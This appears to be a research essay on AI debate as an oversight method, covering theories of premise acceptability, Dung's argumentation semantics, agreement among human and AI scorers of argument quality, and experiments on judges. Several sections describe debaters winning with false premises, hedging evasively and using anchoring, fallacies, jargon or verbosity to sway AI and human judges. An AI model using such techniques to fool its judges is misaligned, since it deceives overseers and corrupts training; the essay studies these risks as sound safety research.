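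Freeman's condition seems slightly wrong, because further evidence does not always catch the mistake. Suppose a third engineer's opinion costs £100 and has a one in ten chance of revealing a mistake that would cost £500. The opinion saves £50 on average, so it is not worth buying, but Freeman's condition would require it because £100 is less than £500. It would be better to compare the cost of the evidence with the loss it can be expected to prevent.

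Freeman also asks about a spectator at the trial who hears the same witness as the juror but has no vote. If only harm to oneself mattered, the spectator could accept testimony that the juror could not. Freeman prefers to count the harm to people in general, which gives both the same standard. AI debate needs this version because an AI judge loses nothing when a patch fails. Somebody has to tell it how much a mistake would harm the program's users. If the verdict also rewards the debater, the harm includes whatever the debater learns from winning with a false premise, which could easily exceed the damage from one bad patch.

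### Should premises also be true?

Johnson helped establish acceptability as a standard and later decided it was not enough. *Logical Self-Defense* treats the complaint that a premise is false as a criticism of the premise's substance, not of the argument's logic. But in *The Problem of Truth for Theories of Argument*, Johnson (1998) argues that logicians should require true premises. People naturally object to an argument by saying that a premise is false. And if arguing is a way of reaching the truth, it is hard to see how false premises could lead us to it.

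Johnson's main argument is that theorists who give up truth go on using it. In their own textbook, Johnson and Blair tell readers to test a premise's relevance by supposing that it is true and asking what this implies about the conclusion. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, who take some care to avoid the word "truth", still call premises inconsistent when they cannot be true together. This observation is fair, but it proves less than Johnson wants, because a judge can suppose that a premise is true and work out what would follow without finding out whether it is.

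Johnson also gives six arguments against requiring truth and admits that the paper doesn't answer them. One concerns premises that are only just false. If someone says that all major cities celebrated the new year with fireworks, when Tokyo and Madrid did not, the claim is false, but an argument that uses it in passing may be only slightly weaker for it. Similarly, in the debate about the patch, "all 400 tests pass" is false if 399 pass and one did not run because of a network fault. A judge who required strict truth would have to fail A for that, and B would learn to look for such slips instead of the serious flaw.

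Govier's case against requiring true premises is partly historical. Scientists in earlier centuries often reasoned carefully from beliefs we now think are false, and it would be odd to say that none of their arguments was cogent. She also warned that if people should be convinced only by arguments with true premises, in many times and places they should not have been convinced by arguments at all.

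The philosopher Derek Allen replies in *Should We Assess the Basic Premises of an Argument for Truth or Acceptability?* (1997) that what makes an argument good is a separate question from when a person should be convinced by it. Philosophers widely agree that nobody can know something false, and they hold to this even though truth is often hard to establish. In the same way, it may often be hard to tell whether an argument is good.

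Allen gives the example of a murder trial in which the jury hears that White's fingerprints were on the weapon, that a hidden camera filmed White committing the murder, and that White confessed freely. Suppose all three statements are false but the jury has strong reasons to believe them. The jurors are right to be convinced, yet the statements do not support the conclusion that White is guilty. Allen therefore distinguishes two senses of "good argument". An argument is logically good if its premises are true and support the conclusion. It is good relative to a person if that person has good reason to accept its premises and to think that they support the conclusion.

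Govier also argues on practical grounds that a usable standard has to rely on acceptability, because people often cannot tell what is true. Allen doubts that acceptability is always easier to establish than truth. Whether it is reasonable for someone to accept a premise depends on their experiences and other beliefs, which can be hard to discover, and people normally defend a premise as reasonable by giving evidence that it is true. But Allen concedes that the two standards sometimes differ in practice. For example, we can't say whether there is intelligent life on other planets, so a truth standard leaves an argument with that premise undecided. By the acceptability standard, the argument fails for now, because we have no good reason to accept the premise at present. Most of the time, a judge who knows less than the debaters will also be unable to say whether a premise is true.

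Biro and Siegel take a middle position. They hold that arguments aim at truth, because to believe something is to believe that it is true. But like Govier, they accept that an excellent argument can have a false conclusion.

The dispute therefore changes little for the judge, which can act only on what it has reason to believe, but it matters a great deal to whoever hands out the rewards. Suppose that in Allen's trial the prosecutor planted the fingerprints and forged the film. The jury did nothing wrong, but a training process that rewards the prosecutor for the conviction makes forgery more likely next time. Developers therefore need a check on truth that is separate from the judge's verdict. For example, they could investigate a sample of winning premises after the debate and withdraw the reward for the false ones.

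### Arguments that survive attack

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory of acceptability that considers only which arguments attack which others. It leaves out their content and does not mention truth or belief. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) restates the definition: an argument *X* is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments *S* if *S* can defend it, meaning that for every argument *Y* that attacks *X*, some member of *S* attacks *Y*.

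This makes acceptability relative to a set, so one still has to choose the set. The most cautious choice is the grounded extension. To build it, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument that these defend, then adds every argument that the enlarged set defends, and continues until there is nothing to add. Formally, let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to *S*. For a finite number of arguments, one gets the grounded extension by applying *F* repeatedly, starting from the empty set, until the result stops changing.

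The debate about the patch so far contains three arguments:

- A: All 400 tests pass, so the patch is correct.
- B: No test uses an empty list, and the patch probably crashes on one.
- C: The program rejects empty lists before the patched code runs.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so the calculation goes:

*F*(∅) = {C}

*F*({C}) = {A, C}

*F*({A, C}) = {A, C}

C defeats B, the only argument that attacks A, and so reinstates A. But C is false and the patch does crash, so the surviving arguments, A and C, support the wrong answer.

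Suppose Debater B now finds an error log in which an empty list reached the patched code last week. Call this argument D. It attacks C, and nothing attacks D. The calculation now gives *F*(∅) = {D} and then *F*({D}) = {B, D}, so A and C are no longer accepted. The patch and the first three arguments are the same as before, but the result has changed because the calculation tests arguments only against the attacks that somebody has listed.

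Two arguments can also attack each other. Suppose one debater says only that the patch handles empty lists, and the other says only that it does not. Neither argument is free from attack, so the grounded extension contains neither. Dung's theory also defines a more permissive notion, the preferred extension, which is a set that has no internal attacks, defends all its members, and can't be enlarged without losing one of these properties. This example has two preferred extensions, one for each claim. A judge who asked only whether a position can defend itself would have to say yes to both debaters, whereas a judge who used the grounded extension would leave the question open until someone produced a further argument.

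### The debate as a game

Computer scientists have turned the grounded extension into a two-player game. The proponent puts forward an argument, and then the opponent and proponent take turns, each attacking the argument the other has just made. The proponent may not use the same argument twice, and a player who has no reply loses. If the number of arguments is finite, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the opening argument is in the grounded extension.

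Each argument in the grounded extension enters at some round of the calculation, and arguments from earlier rounds defend it. If the opening argument is in the extension, the proponent can therefore answer every attack with an argument from an earlier round than their previous one, until they reach an argument that nothing attacks. If the opening argument is not in the extension, it has at least one attacker that no member of the extension attacks. The opponent plays that attacker, and any reply the proponent makes is then also outside the extension. The opponent can repeat this until the proponent runs out of new arguments.

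The game has the same form as the debates that Irving and colleagues analysed. In both, a single win proves very little unless the players are good, because a proponent with a bad argument can win if the opponent misses the right attack. Even a very capable opponent will miss it if the argument is obfuscated.

Dung's theory differs from AI debate mainly in that it starts with a complete list of arguments and attacks. A computer can quickly work out the grounded extension from that list, without any debate. An AI debate has no such list, so the judge has to decide which of the debaters' arguments really attack which.

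The judge's decision about which objections count as attacks can decide the debate. If every objection counts, an unanswered complaint about variable names defeats A as thoroughly as a demonstrated crash, and whoever speaks last wins. To avoid this, the judge must be able to reject the last objection on its merits, which again requires asking whether its premises are acceptable.

Survival is therefore good evidence for a claim only if the opponent would probably find any refutation and the judge would probably recognise it. Suppose B finds the error log in 70% of debates and, when B does, the judge recognises 80% of the time that the log refutes C. C then falls in 56% of debates and survives in the other 44%, even though it is false. A stronger opponent would find the log more often but would not make the judge any better at recognising that it refutes C.

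Castagna and colleagues used a program to calculate which arguments were acceptable. They had a small open language model, Mistral 7B, write three short answers to a question and three supporting arguments for each, then identify which of these conflicted. A solver computed the grounded extension, or a preferred one if the grounded extension was empty. The model then answered the question again, using a summary of the surviving arguments. GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten on a benchmark of 80 two-part questions, and the researchers checked its marks. The average score rose from 5.96 to 6.09. Reasoning improved from 4.05 to 4.25, mathematics stayed at 2.80, and writing got slightly worse. These differences are too small to show much, and today's models are far stronger. The solver correctly works out what follows from the list of attacks, but the language model that wrote the arguments also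 decided what went on that list, and a better solver would not remove this limit.

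## Can cogency be scored consistently, even where no right answer is known?

Scoring cogency, like deciding which arguments attack which, takes judgment. If one judge finds an argument's premises sufficient and another doesn't, a debater's reward depends partly on which judge it gets. Researchers have measured how often scorers agree, first with people and later with AI models.

### Fifteen scores for one argument

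Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, drew up the list of qualities that researchers in this field most often use. It has three main headings. Cogency is the standard of Johnson, Blair and Govier. Effectiveness is success in persuading the target audience. Reasonableness is a contribution to settling the disagreement that the audience can accept. Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency each appear twice, in a local form under cogency and a global form under reasonableness:

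| | Local (cogency) | Global (reasonableness) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | The premise is rationally worthy of belief | The audience accepts that these arguments deserve consideration, and the way the author states them |
| Relevance | The premise counts for or against the conclusion | The argument helps to resolve the issue |
| Sufficiency | The premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion | The argument adequately rebuts the objections one can anticipate |

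Effectiveness has five parts: credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement. With an overall score, this makes fifteen.

Three of the researchers then scored 320 posts from online debate sites on issues such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. They rated each quality low, medium or high. All three considered 304 of the posts to be arguments. The majority score for cogency was low for 150 of these and high for only 23. Just one post scored high for global sufficiency, because hardly any answered an objection.

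### How far people agree

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means the scorers systematically disagree. On a scale from low to high, a disagreement between low and high counts more than one between low and medium.

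For example, suppose two scorers each call half of 100 arguments cogent. If they chose at random, they would disagree on about 50 of them. If they actually disagree on 28, alpha is 1 − 28/50 = 0.44.

Wachsmuth and colleagues report the same figure for cogency. Across their fifteen qualities, alpha ran from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. But each figure covers only the two of the three scorers who agreed most on that quality. For all three scorers, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.38 for cogency and 0.27 for local sufficiency. In an earlier trial with seven scorers and simpler guidelines, no quality had an alpha above 0.22.

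At least two of the three experts gave the same cogency score to 91.8% of the posts, but this would happen 78% of the time if each expert picked one of the three scores at random. All three agreed on 40.1% of the posts.

People without training did somewhat worse on cogency. For a follow-up paper, *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) paid 102 online workers to score the same posts, with ten ratings per post. Agreement between the workers' average scores and the experts' was 0.27 for cogency and 0.18 for local sufficiency. When the researchers split the ratings into two sets of five, agreement with the experts on cogency was 0.38 for one set and 0.05 for the other, so five untrained scorers are evidently too few.

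*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) reports scores for 5,285 texts. The expert scorers, who had advanced degrees in linguistics, found it hard to tell the fifteen qualities apart, so the researchers kept only the three main headings and the overall score. Agreement on cogency between experts and online workers was 0.42 for answers on a question-and-answer site, but only 0.14 for debate posts, the type of text closest to an AI debate.

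Some of this disagreement was about what a text meant. One post argued against free speech on the ground that "Our Leader's beliefs could be challenged". One expert took it literally and gave it 1 out of 5 for effectiveness, while another read it as irony and gave it 5.

### Do scorers separate cogency from persuasion?

If scorers can't tell a cogent argument from a persuasive one, asking a judge to score cogency will reward persuasion. The 2017 scores give some reason to worry about this. On average, an expert's scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81 (where 1 would be a perfect match). Cogency correlated less strongly with two of its own components, local acceptability (0.64) and local relevance (0.61).

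The follow-up study used 736 pairs of posts in which other people had already chosen the more convincing post. Differences in cogency and in effectiveness each had a rank correlation of 0.59 with these choices.

Longer posts also tended to get higher scores. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained simple programs to predict the experts' average scores from the text of the posts. A program that used only measures of length predicted cogency with an average error of 0.37 points, compared with 0.44 for guessing the average every time. A program that also used vocabulary, style, spelling, evidence and other features did no better. Lauscher and colleagues found correlations between length and cogency of 0.34 to 0.44. Part of this connection may be legitimate, because a longer post has room for more premises, but an AI debater can add words much more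 easily than evidence.

None of this proves that people cannot separate cogency from persuasion. Good reasons persuade people, so the two should often go together in ordinary writing. A proper test would use arguments that persuade without being cogent, and posts from debate sites were not chosen for that. Debaters trained to win might produce many such arguments, so a scorer who does reasonably well on debate posts could still do badly on these debaters' arguments.

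### AI models as scorers

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, score the 2017 posts several times. PaLM 2's repeated scores agreed with one another at up to 0.99, while the human experts' scores agreed at 0.40. But consistent scores can still be wrong. On posts where all three experts had given the same score for local sufficiency, GPT-3.5's scores systematically differed from theirs.

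Adding five sets of PaLM 2 scores to the experts' three sets raised overall agreement from 0.40 to 0.50. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues count this in favour of using models as extra scorers. This seems weak evidence, because five nearly identical sets out of eight will tend to raise average agreement even if they are wrong.

It may be easier to compare two arguments than to score one. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked 12 models which of two arguments was better, or whether they tied. They did this for 13,952 pairs, separately for logic, rhetoric and contribution to the discussion. They then used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument *i* a strength γᵢ such that

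P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The strengths that best fit all the comparisons give a ranking of the arguments, even though most pairs were never compared directly.

The best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, made the same choice as a human in 53% of pairs. Random choices matched in 36%, and always choosing the first argument matched in 46–48%, depending on the quality being judged. The model's advantage was larger in the rankings, where its correlation with the human ranking was 0.48, against 0.12 for always choosing the first argument.

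Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, which they call moderate. Kappa, like alpha, should be about zero for random choices, but their random baseline has a kappa of 0.286, so 0.493 is less impressive than it looks. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

The model matched people almost equally often on logic (53.0%), rhetoric (52.8%) and contribution to the discussion (53.0%). This may be because both the people and the model were mostly reporting a general impression, but the similar rates don't show this.

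In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models on 46 tasks involving arguments and concluded that judging quality is the hardest skill for the models. GPT-4.1, the best of them, had an F1 score of 0.48 on quality tasks, against 0.56 on reasoning tasks such as spotting fallacies and 0.66 on tasks such as identifying which side an argument takes. F1 combines the share of each class's items that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Larger models had less of an advantage on quality than on most other skills.

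The models in both 2026 studies are well behind today's best, which may do better. But any model's score on such tests is limited. One ArgBench task is to reproduce the 2017 ratings, on which the experts often disagreed. A model that judged every argument perfectly would still lose marks wherever the recorded rating was wrong or only one of several reasonable ratings.

### Is the disagreement a mistake?

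In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop treating all disagreement between scorers as noise. People with different values and experiences may reasonably judge an argument differently, and averaging their scores hides minority views. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 collections of scored arguments and found that only 24 gave each person's scores separately. In three collections, researchers had excluded scorers who disagreed too much with the others, which made agreement look higher than it was.

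This view fits cogency quite well, because two scorers who know different things can disagree about whether a premise is acceptable and both be right. They may also reasonably want different amounts of evidence.

But Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that not all disagreement is of this type. A scorer who thinks the missing test for an empty list has nothing to do with whether the patch is correct has made a mistake. The scores alone don't show which type a disagreement is. It would help to record a reason with each score, so that somebody can check whether the scorers disagree about values or facts, or whether one of them misread the argument.

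### Scoring a defence instead of an answer

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers, but moral questions have no agreed answers. Henselmans and colleagues propose scoring how well a model defends its verdict, whatever the verdict is. A model that argues from consequences and one that argues from duties could both score well.

Scoring cogency where no right answer is known is appealing because people who disagree about what to do can often agree that one defence contradicts itself or never answers the question. Experimenters also don't have to assign a debater the wrong side, as most debate experiments do, and then wonder whether it lost because its position was false or because it argued half-heartedly.

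Their protocol has four phases:

1. A model reads a dilemma and gives its verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote before the verdict from the justification it then presented.
2. An AI judge identifies the argumentation scheme in each of these texts and adapts the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score each answer from 1 to 3 for acceptability, relevance and good grounds. They then score the whole defence for global acceptability, relevance and sufficiency.

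A defence fails if any of these scores is 1, which means "criterion not met". The judges also rate how far the model keeps to its position, but this rating does not count towards failure.

Henselmans and colleagues used 200 dilemmas from a benchmark called MoralChoice, all from the part where neither option is clearly better. With nine models, two texts from each model per dilemma, and two judges, there would be 7,200 sets of scores, which they call cells. They could not score GPT-5.4's reasoning, because OpenAI encrypts it, and they lost another 22 cells to refusals and formatting errors, which left 6,778.

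| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Cells that failed | Keeps to its position (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.81 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.86 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 0.91 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 0.72 |
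| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 0.62 |

Overall, 18.2% of cells failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two thirds of the failures. Claude mostly failed on "global sufficiency" (51.1% of its cells). Llama failed on "good grounds" in 46.9% of cells and on "global sufficiency" in 29.8%.

Average scores fit the definition of cogency badly, although Henselmans and colleagues prefer them for comparing models because most models rarely fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same average, even though Claude failed about thirteen times as often, because Claude's higher acceptability scores offset its low sufficiency scores. Cogency requires all three conditions, so a plausible premise can't make up for missing grounds. The failure rate doesn't allow this kind of offsetting, but it is strict, because a cell contains about 21 scores on average and a single 1 is enough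 to fail it.

For every model, fewer than 0.5% of cells failed on relevance, and average relevance scores for individual answers were between 0.95 and 0.99. Perhaps these models almost never give an irrelevant reason, or perhaps the judges count anything on the same topic as relevant. We can't tell which from this study, so it provides little evidence about whether AI judges can spot an irrelevant premise.

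The models in the study also defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than the justification they presented. Their scores for good grounds, for example, were 0.027 points higher. This may be because they could see both texts when defending the reasoning, but only the justification when defending it. Each model's justification used a different argumentation scheme from its reasoning in at least 20% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning texts and about 16% of the justifications. A judge who scores the justification may therefore be scoring an argument that played little part in the decision.

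### What 89.6% agreement means

The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases. This is less than it sounds, because most defences passed. If each judge failed 18.2% of them at random, they would still agree about 70% of the time:

0.182² + 0.818² ≈ 0.70

Agreement of 89.6% would then correspond to a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.65. That is still clearly better than the human scorers of 2017 achieved, although they had the harder task of choosing among three levels instead of pass or fail.

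The judges agreed much less on the two models that failed most. They differed on 29% of Claude's cells and 30% of Llama's, which by the same rough calculation gives an alpha of about 0.4. Llama often ignored the required answer format, so some of its scores reflect an error in how the researchers separated its reasoning from its answer. Claude was also one of its own judges. GPT-5.4 failed Claude on global sufficiency about as often as Claude failed itself, which Henselmans and colleagues find reassuring, but similar failure rates don't show that the two judges failed the same defences.

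A person reviewed the 352 cases where the judges disagreed, but not those where they agreed, so any mistake the judges shared stayed in the results. Using judges from different companies reduces this risk, but they learned from much of the same human writing and may favor the same things. Agreement between the judges shows that the scores don't depend much on which one is used, but the scores could still be wrong.

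### When a defence starts to hedge

The most awkward result is that defences with low scores for good grounds contained more hedging. Words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" made up 1.34% of the words in these defences and 0.88% in the others, or about ten words instead of six or seven in a defence of 750 words. Phrases such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 27% of the low-scoring defences and 19% of the others. Length made little difference this time, with medians of 738 words for low-scoring defences and 767 for high-scoring ones.

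The models contradicted themselves or gave up their argument in only 2.1% of cells, all of which also failed on global sufficiency. Much more often, a model stated its verdict and then weakened it when the critical questions came up.

Suppose a model advises a nurse to report a colleague's mistake. When asked the critical question of whether the colleague might lose their job, the model replies that this could happen, and that its advice may hold only if the hospital protects staff who make honest mistakes. The model could be thoughtfully correcting advice that was too broad, or it could be retreating from every difficulty to avoid being pinned down, as the dishonest debaters did in Barnes and colleagues' trials. The rubric records only that the claim has become narrower. Henselmans and colleagues say that whether the narrowing is justified is a normative question, which the structure of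 the argument can't settle.

A search for phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection", meant to check whether models were openly conceding points, found none in 96.7% of defences. The defences that did contain such phrases tended to score lower, but there were too few of them to settle the matter.

Scoring revised claims is a serious problem for a standard based on cogency. If Debater A retreats from "the patch is correct" to "the patch is probably correct" after hearing the objection about the empty list, the new claim needs less support, and A's argument has improved. But a judge who asks whether A defended the original claim will mark A down. A debater who ignores the objection and confidently repeats the original claim might get a better score.

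The study doesn't show that the judges penalised hedging itself. A model may hedge because its argument is weak, in which case it deserves the low score. Researchers could test this by rewriting some defences to sound more confident while giving exactly the same reasons, then having the judges score both versions. If the confident versions score higher, the judges are responding to tone.

### How to check a standard without an answer key

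This method doesn't need an answer key, which makes it useful for moral questions, but without one the scores are hard to validate. If a defence of lying to a patient scores 0.9 and a defence of telling the truth scores 0.8, nobody can look up which is right. Cogent arguments can also support opposite conclusions, so the difference in scores may not be a reason to prefer either verdict. Henselmans and colleagues suggest the more modest use of filtering out defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. That seems justified as a minimum requirement, although a defence can pass the filter and still support a terrible decision.

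Researchers could test part of the method without knowing the right verdicts. They could insert a known flaw into defences that scored well, such as an irrelevant reason, a premise that contradicts the dilemma, or a conclusion much stronger than its support. Good judges should lower the score for that kind of flaw and leave the others mostly unchanged. This would also show whether the near-perfect relevance scores are informative. But it would test only the flaws researchers thought to insert, and a capable model might produce subtler ones.

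Another option is to run the same protocol on questions with known answers and see whether correct answers get better defences. It would be encouraging if they did, but the result might not carry over to questions without known answers. A judge can sometimes check a premise directly in mathematics or programming, whereas much of a moral dilemma depends on how to weigh one value against another, and the judge may give higher scores to defences that appeal to values it shares.

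Henselmans and colleagues would rather have the AI system justify its decision to the people it affects, and let them accept or reject the justification. A concession could then count as a success if it answered someone's legitimate complaint. This gives the people affected a proper role, but it also brings back the problem that what an audience accepts can differ from what it should accept. Henselmans and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are now more persuasive than expert human debaters, so the people affected might accept a justification because the system presented it well.

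## Why do human judges side with poorly supported arguments?

Human judges sometimes side with a weaker argument because it was presented well, but there are other causes. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the reasons human supervision of AI may go wrong. These causes call for different remedies. A judge who missed the decisive sentence needs to read more carefully, but careful reading may not help a judge who read a bad argument and found it convincing.

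### What went wrong in earlier debates

Two teams, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, examined the wrong verdicts in their experiments, in which the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues found that judges overlooked a clear argument at least twice as often as they were swayed by rhetoric and style. Many judges also ended the debate too early, some immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues think requiring one more round would easily fix this.

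Khan and colleagues attribute most wrong verdicts in debate to the debater who had the right answer, usually for choosing poor quotations. Those judges may have sided with the better-supported argument even though its answer was wrong. Judges made a more worrying error in consultancy, where they accepted a wrong answer from a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

The researchers assigned these causes by reading transcripts afterwards, but a transcript may not show that a confident tone persuaded the judge. Measuring the effect of presentation requires changing how a side argues while keeping the facts of the case the same.

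### Four ways to dress up a case

Liu and colleagues tried this in an October 2026 study. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had language models write a debate about each. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused whichever innocent suspect readers of the story had found most suspicious. The judges never saw the story. They read six short speeches in which each side recounted the facts, made its accusation and replied to the other. Debaters could interpret the facts in their own favour but could not invent any.

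The researchers then rewrote the accusation and reply of either the right or the wrong side in one of four ways. They made two versions of each rewrite, which gave 64 manipulated debates in addition to the four originals. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

| Manipulation | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
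|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from the opening and measured later evidence against it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used one of seven fallacies, such as a false dilemma or begging the question | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added a second relevant reason and the facts behind it | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

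When the first speaker's side used one of these techniques, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker. When the second speaker's side did, 49.7% chose the first speaker. The average shift towards the manipulated side is half the difference:

(66.9 − 49.7) / 2 = 8.6 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall effect. No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, since only 72 to 76 people judged each one. The differences between the four could also easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from this study whether verbosity works better than jargon.

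### What the 8.6 points measure

Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges and included it in the study only if at least one switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from manipulation that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and a typical first attempt would probably have a smaller effect. But training also reinforces whatever has won before, so this figure may be more relevant than an unselected average.

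The other side's speeches were the same as in the original debate, so opponents did not object when a debater begged the question or respond when a debater added a second reason. Liu and colleagues say that presentation can sway judges even when the other side has the opportunity to respond, but opponents in their experiment could not respond to the manipulation itself. The experiment shows the effect of an unchallenged trick. We don't yet know how much of that effect would survive a good objection, which is the more important question for AI debate.

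In the unmanipulated debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker's side used a manipulation. Taken at face value, this means the techniques greatly helped the second speaker but not the first. But only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, so this could easily be chance.

Judges were right in about 51% of the original debates and about 52% of the manipulated ones, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. So these were close cases, where small nudges are likely to have the most influence. By contrast, a judge who has seen the program crash on an empty list is unlikely to change sides because Debater A calls the crash a "localised input-handling variance".

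An AI judge had also marked both sides of every debate on six qualities, including evidence and argumentation, and a debate passed only if each side scored at least 27 out of 30. All the speeches built around a fallacy passed, with scores classed as "excellent" in the marking scheme, so a judge can miss bad logic even when logic is one of the things it is supposed to mark.

### Which judges resisted?

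After giving their verdicts, judges said whether either side had seemed biased. In the manipulated debates, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% in the original debates, which contained none. Only 88 of the 297 judges who saw a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side. Of these, 48% had sided with it, compared with 63% of the others. Only 33 judges identified the type of manipulation. They sided with the manipulated side less often than the other judges did (45% against 60%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

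The questions came after the verdict, and somebody who has just rejected a speaker may find it easier to call that speaker biased. We therefore can't conclude from the answers that spotting a trick protects people from it. The 88 were also no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). This makes sense, because the manipulated side was right in half the debates, and a judge who marks down every speaker who uses jargon will reject some true claims for being badly put.

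Knowing about biases did not seem to help judges. Those who said they were familiar with the technique in their debate followed it as often as the others did. Judges who were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who were not, though the evidence for this difference is weak.

The judges' explanations are a more promising lead. In 56 of the 242 usable explanations, the judge relied mainly on physical evidence, and 43 of these judges (77%) were right, compared with 86 of the other 186 (46%). But nearly all of this advantage comes from one story, about a stolen diamond necklace, in which the thief's heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly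 worse than the rest.

Physical evidence didn't protect judges from the manipulations either. Of the 45 who relied on it in manipulated debates, 31 (69%) chose the manipulated side. Judges who looked for inconsistencies chose that side in only 2 of 8 cases. That difference is worth testing in an experiment, but eight cases are far too few to support advice. All these figures are correlations. To find out whether attending to physical evidence helps, researchers would have to tell some judges to do it and compare them with others.

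### Does it help to speak first?

Liu and colleagues also report that speaking order had a large effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the original debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%.

But the researchers never reversed the order within a story. The right side spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, and second in the stories about a briefcase and a trophy. The first pair of stories may have produced easier debates, which could also explain the difference. Judging by the votes of people who had read the full stories, each pair seems to have contained one easy mystery and one hard one. That gives some support to a real order effect, but four stories are too few to be sure.

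Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence of the opposite bias, in favour of whoever speaks second. They had both sides write at the same time and showed each debate in both orders. This seems the right precaution whichever speaker the bias favours, because the format should not help or hurt either debater.

### When debate corrects a mistaken belief

Carro and colleagues got more encouraging results in their own experiments, also reported in October 2026 in a paper accepted for the NeurIPS conference. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One pair was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only funded exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to pick the second, which is false. They recruited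 507 people, about half of whom started with the wrong general belief about their subject.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements over three rounds. Judges chose one before the debate and again afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The improvement is real, but some of it may be due to chance, because this group began well below the 50% expected from guessing. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about nine points, which could also happen by chance with groups of this size. However, a separate group that read debates before discussing them also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

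The two studies are compatible, since debate could help people judge correctly on average while still rewarding a certain style of argument. Carro and colleagues asked whether people are more often right after hearing both sides than before, while Liu and colleagues asked whether a side gains by using such a style. The effects might cancel out if both debaters learned the same techniques, but Liu and colleagues manipulated only one side at a time, so their results don't show whether this happens.

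*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people have stronger opinions. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical views about them. In the version presented at the ICML conference, debate outperformed consultancy by 10% overall. Accuracy improved by 15.2% for mainstream judges and by 4.7% for sceptics who had begun by misjudging the claims. So debate most helped people whose outlook already agreed with the evidence, as one would expect if judges test each new premise against what they already believe.

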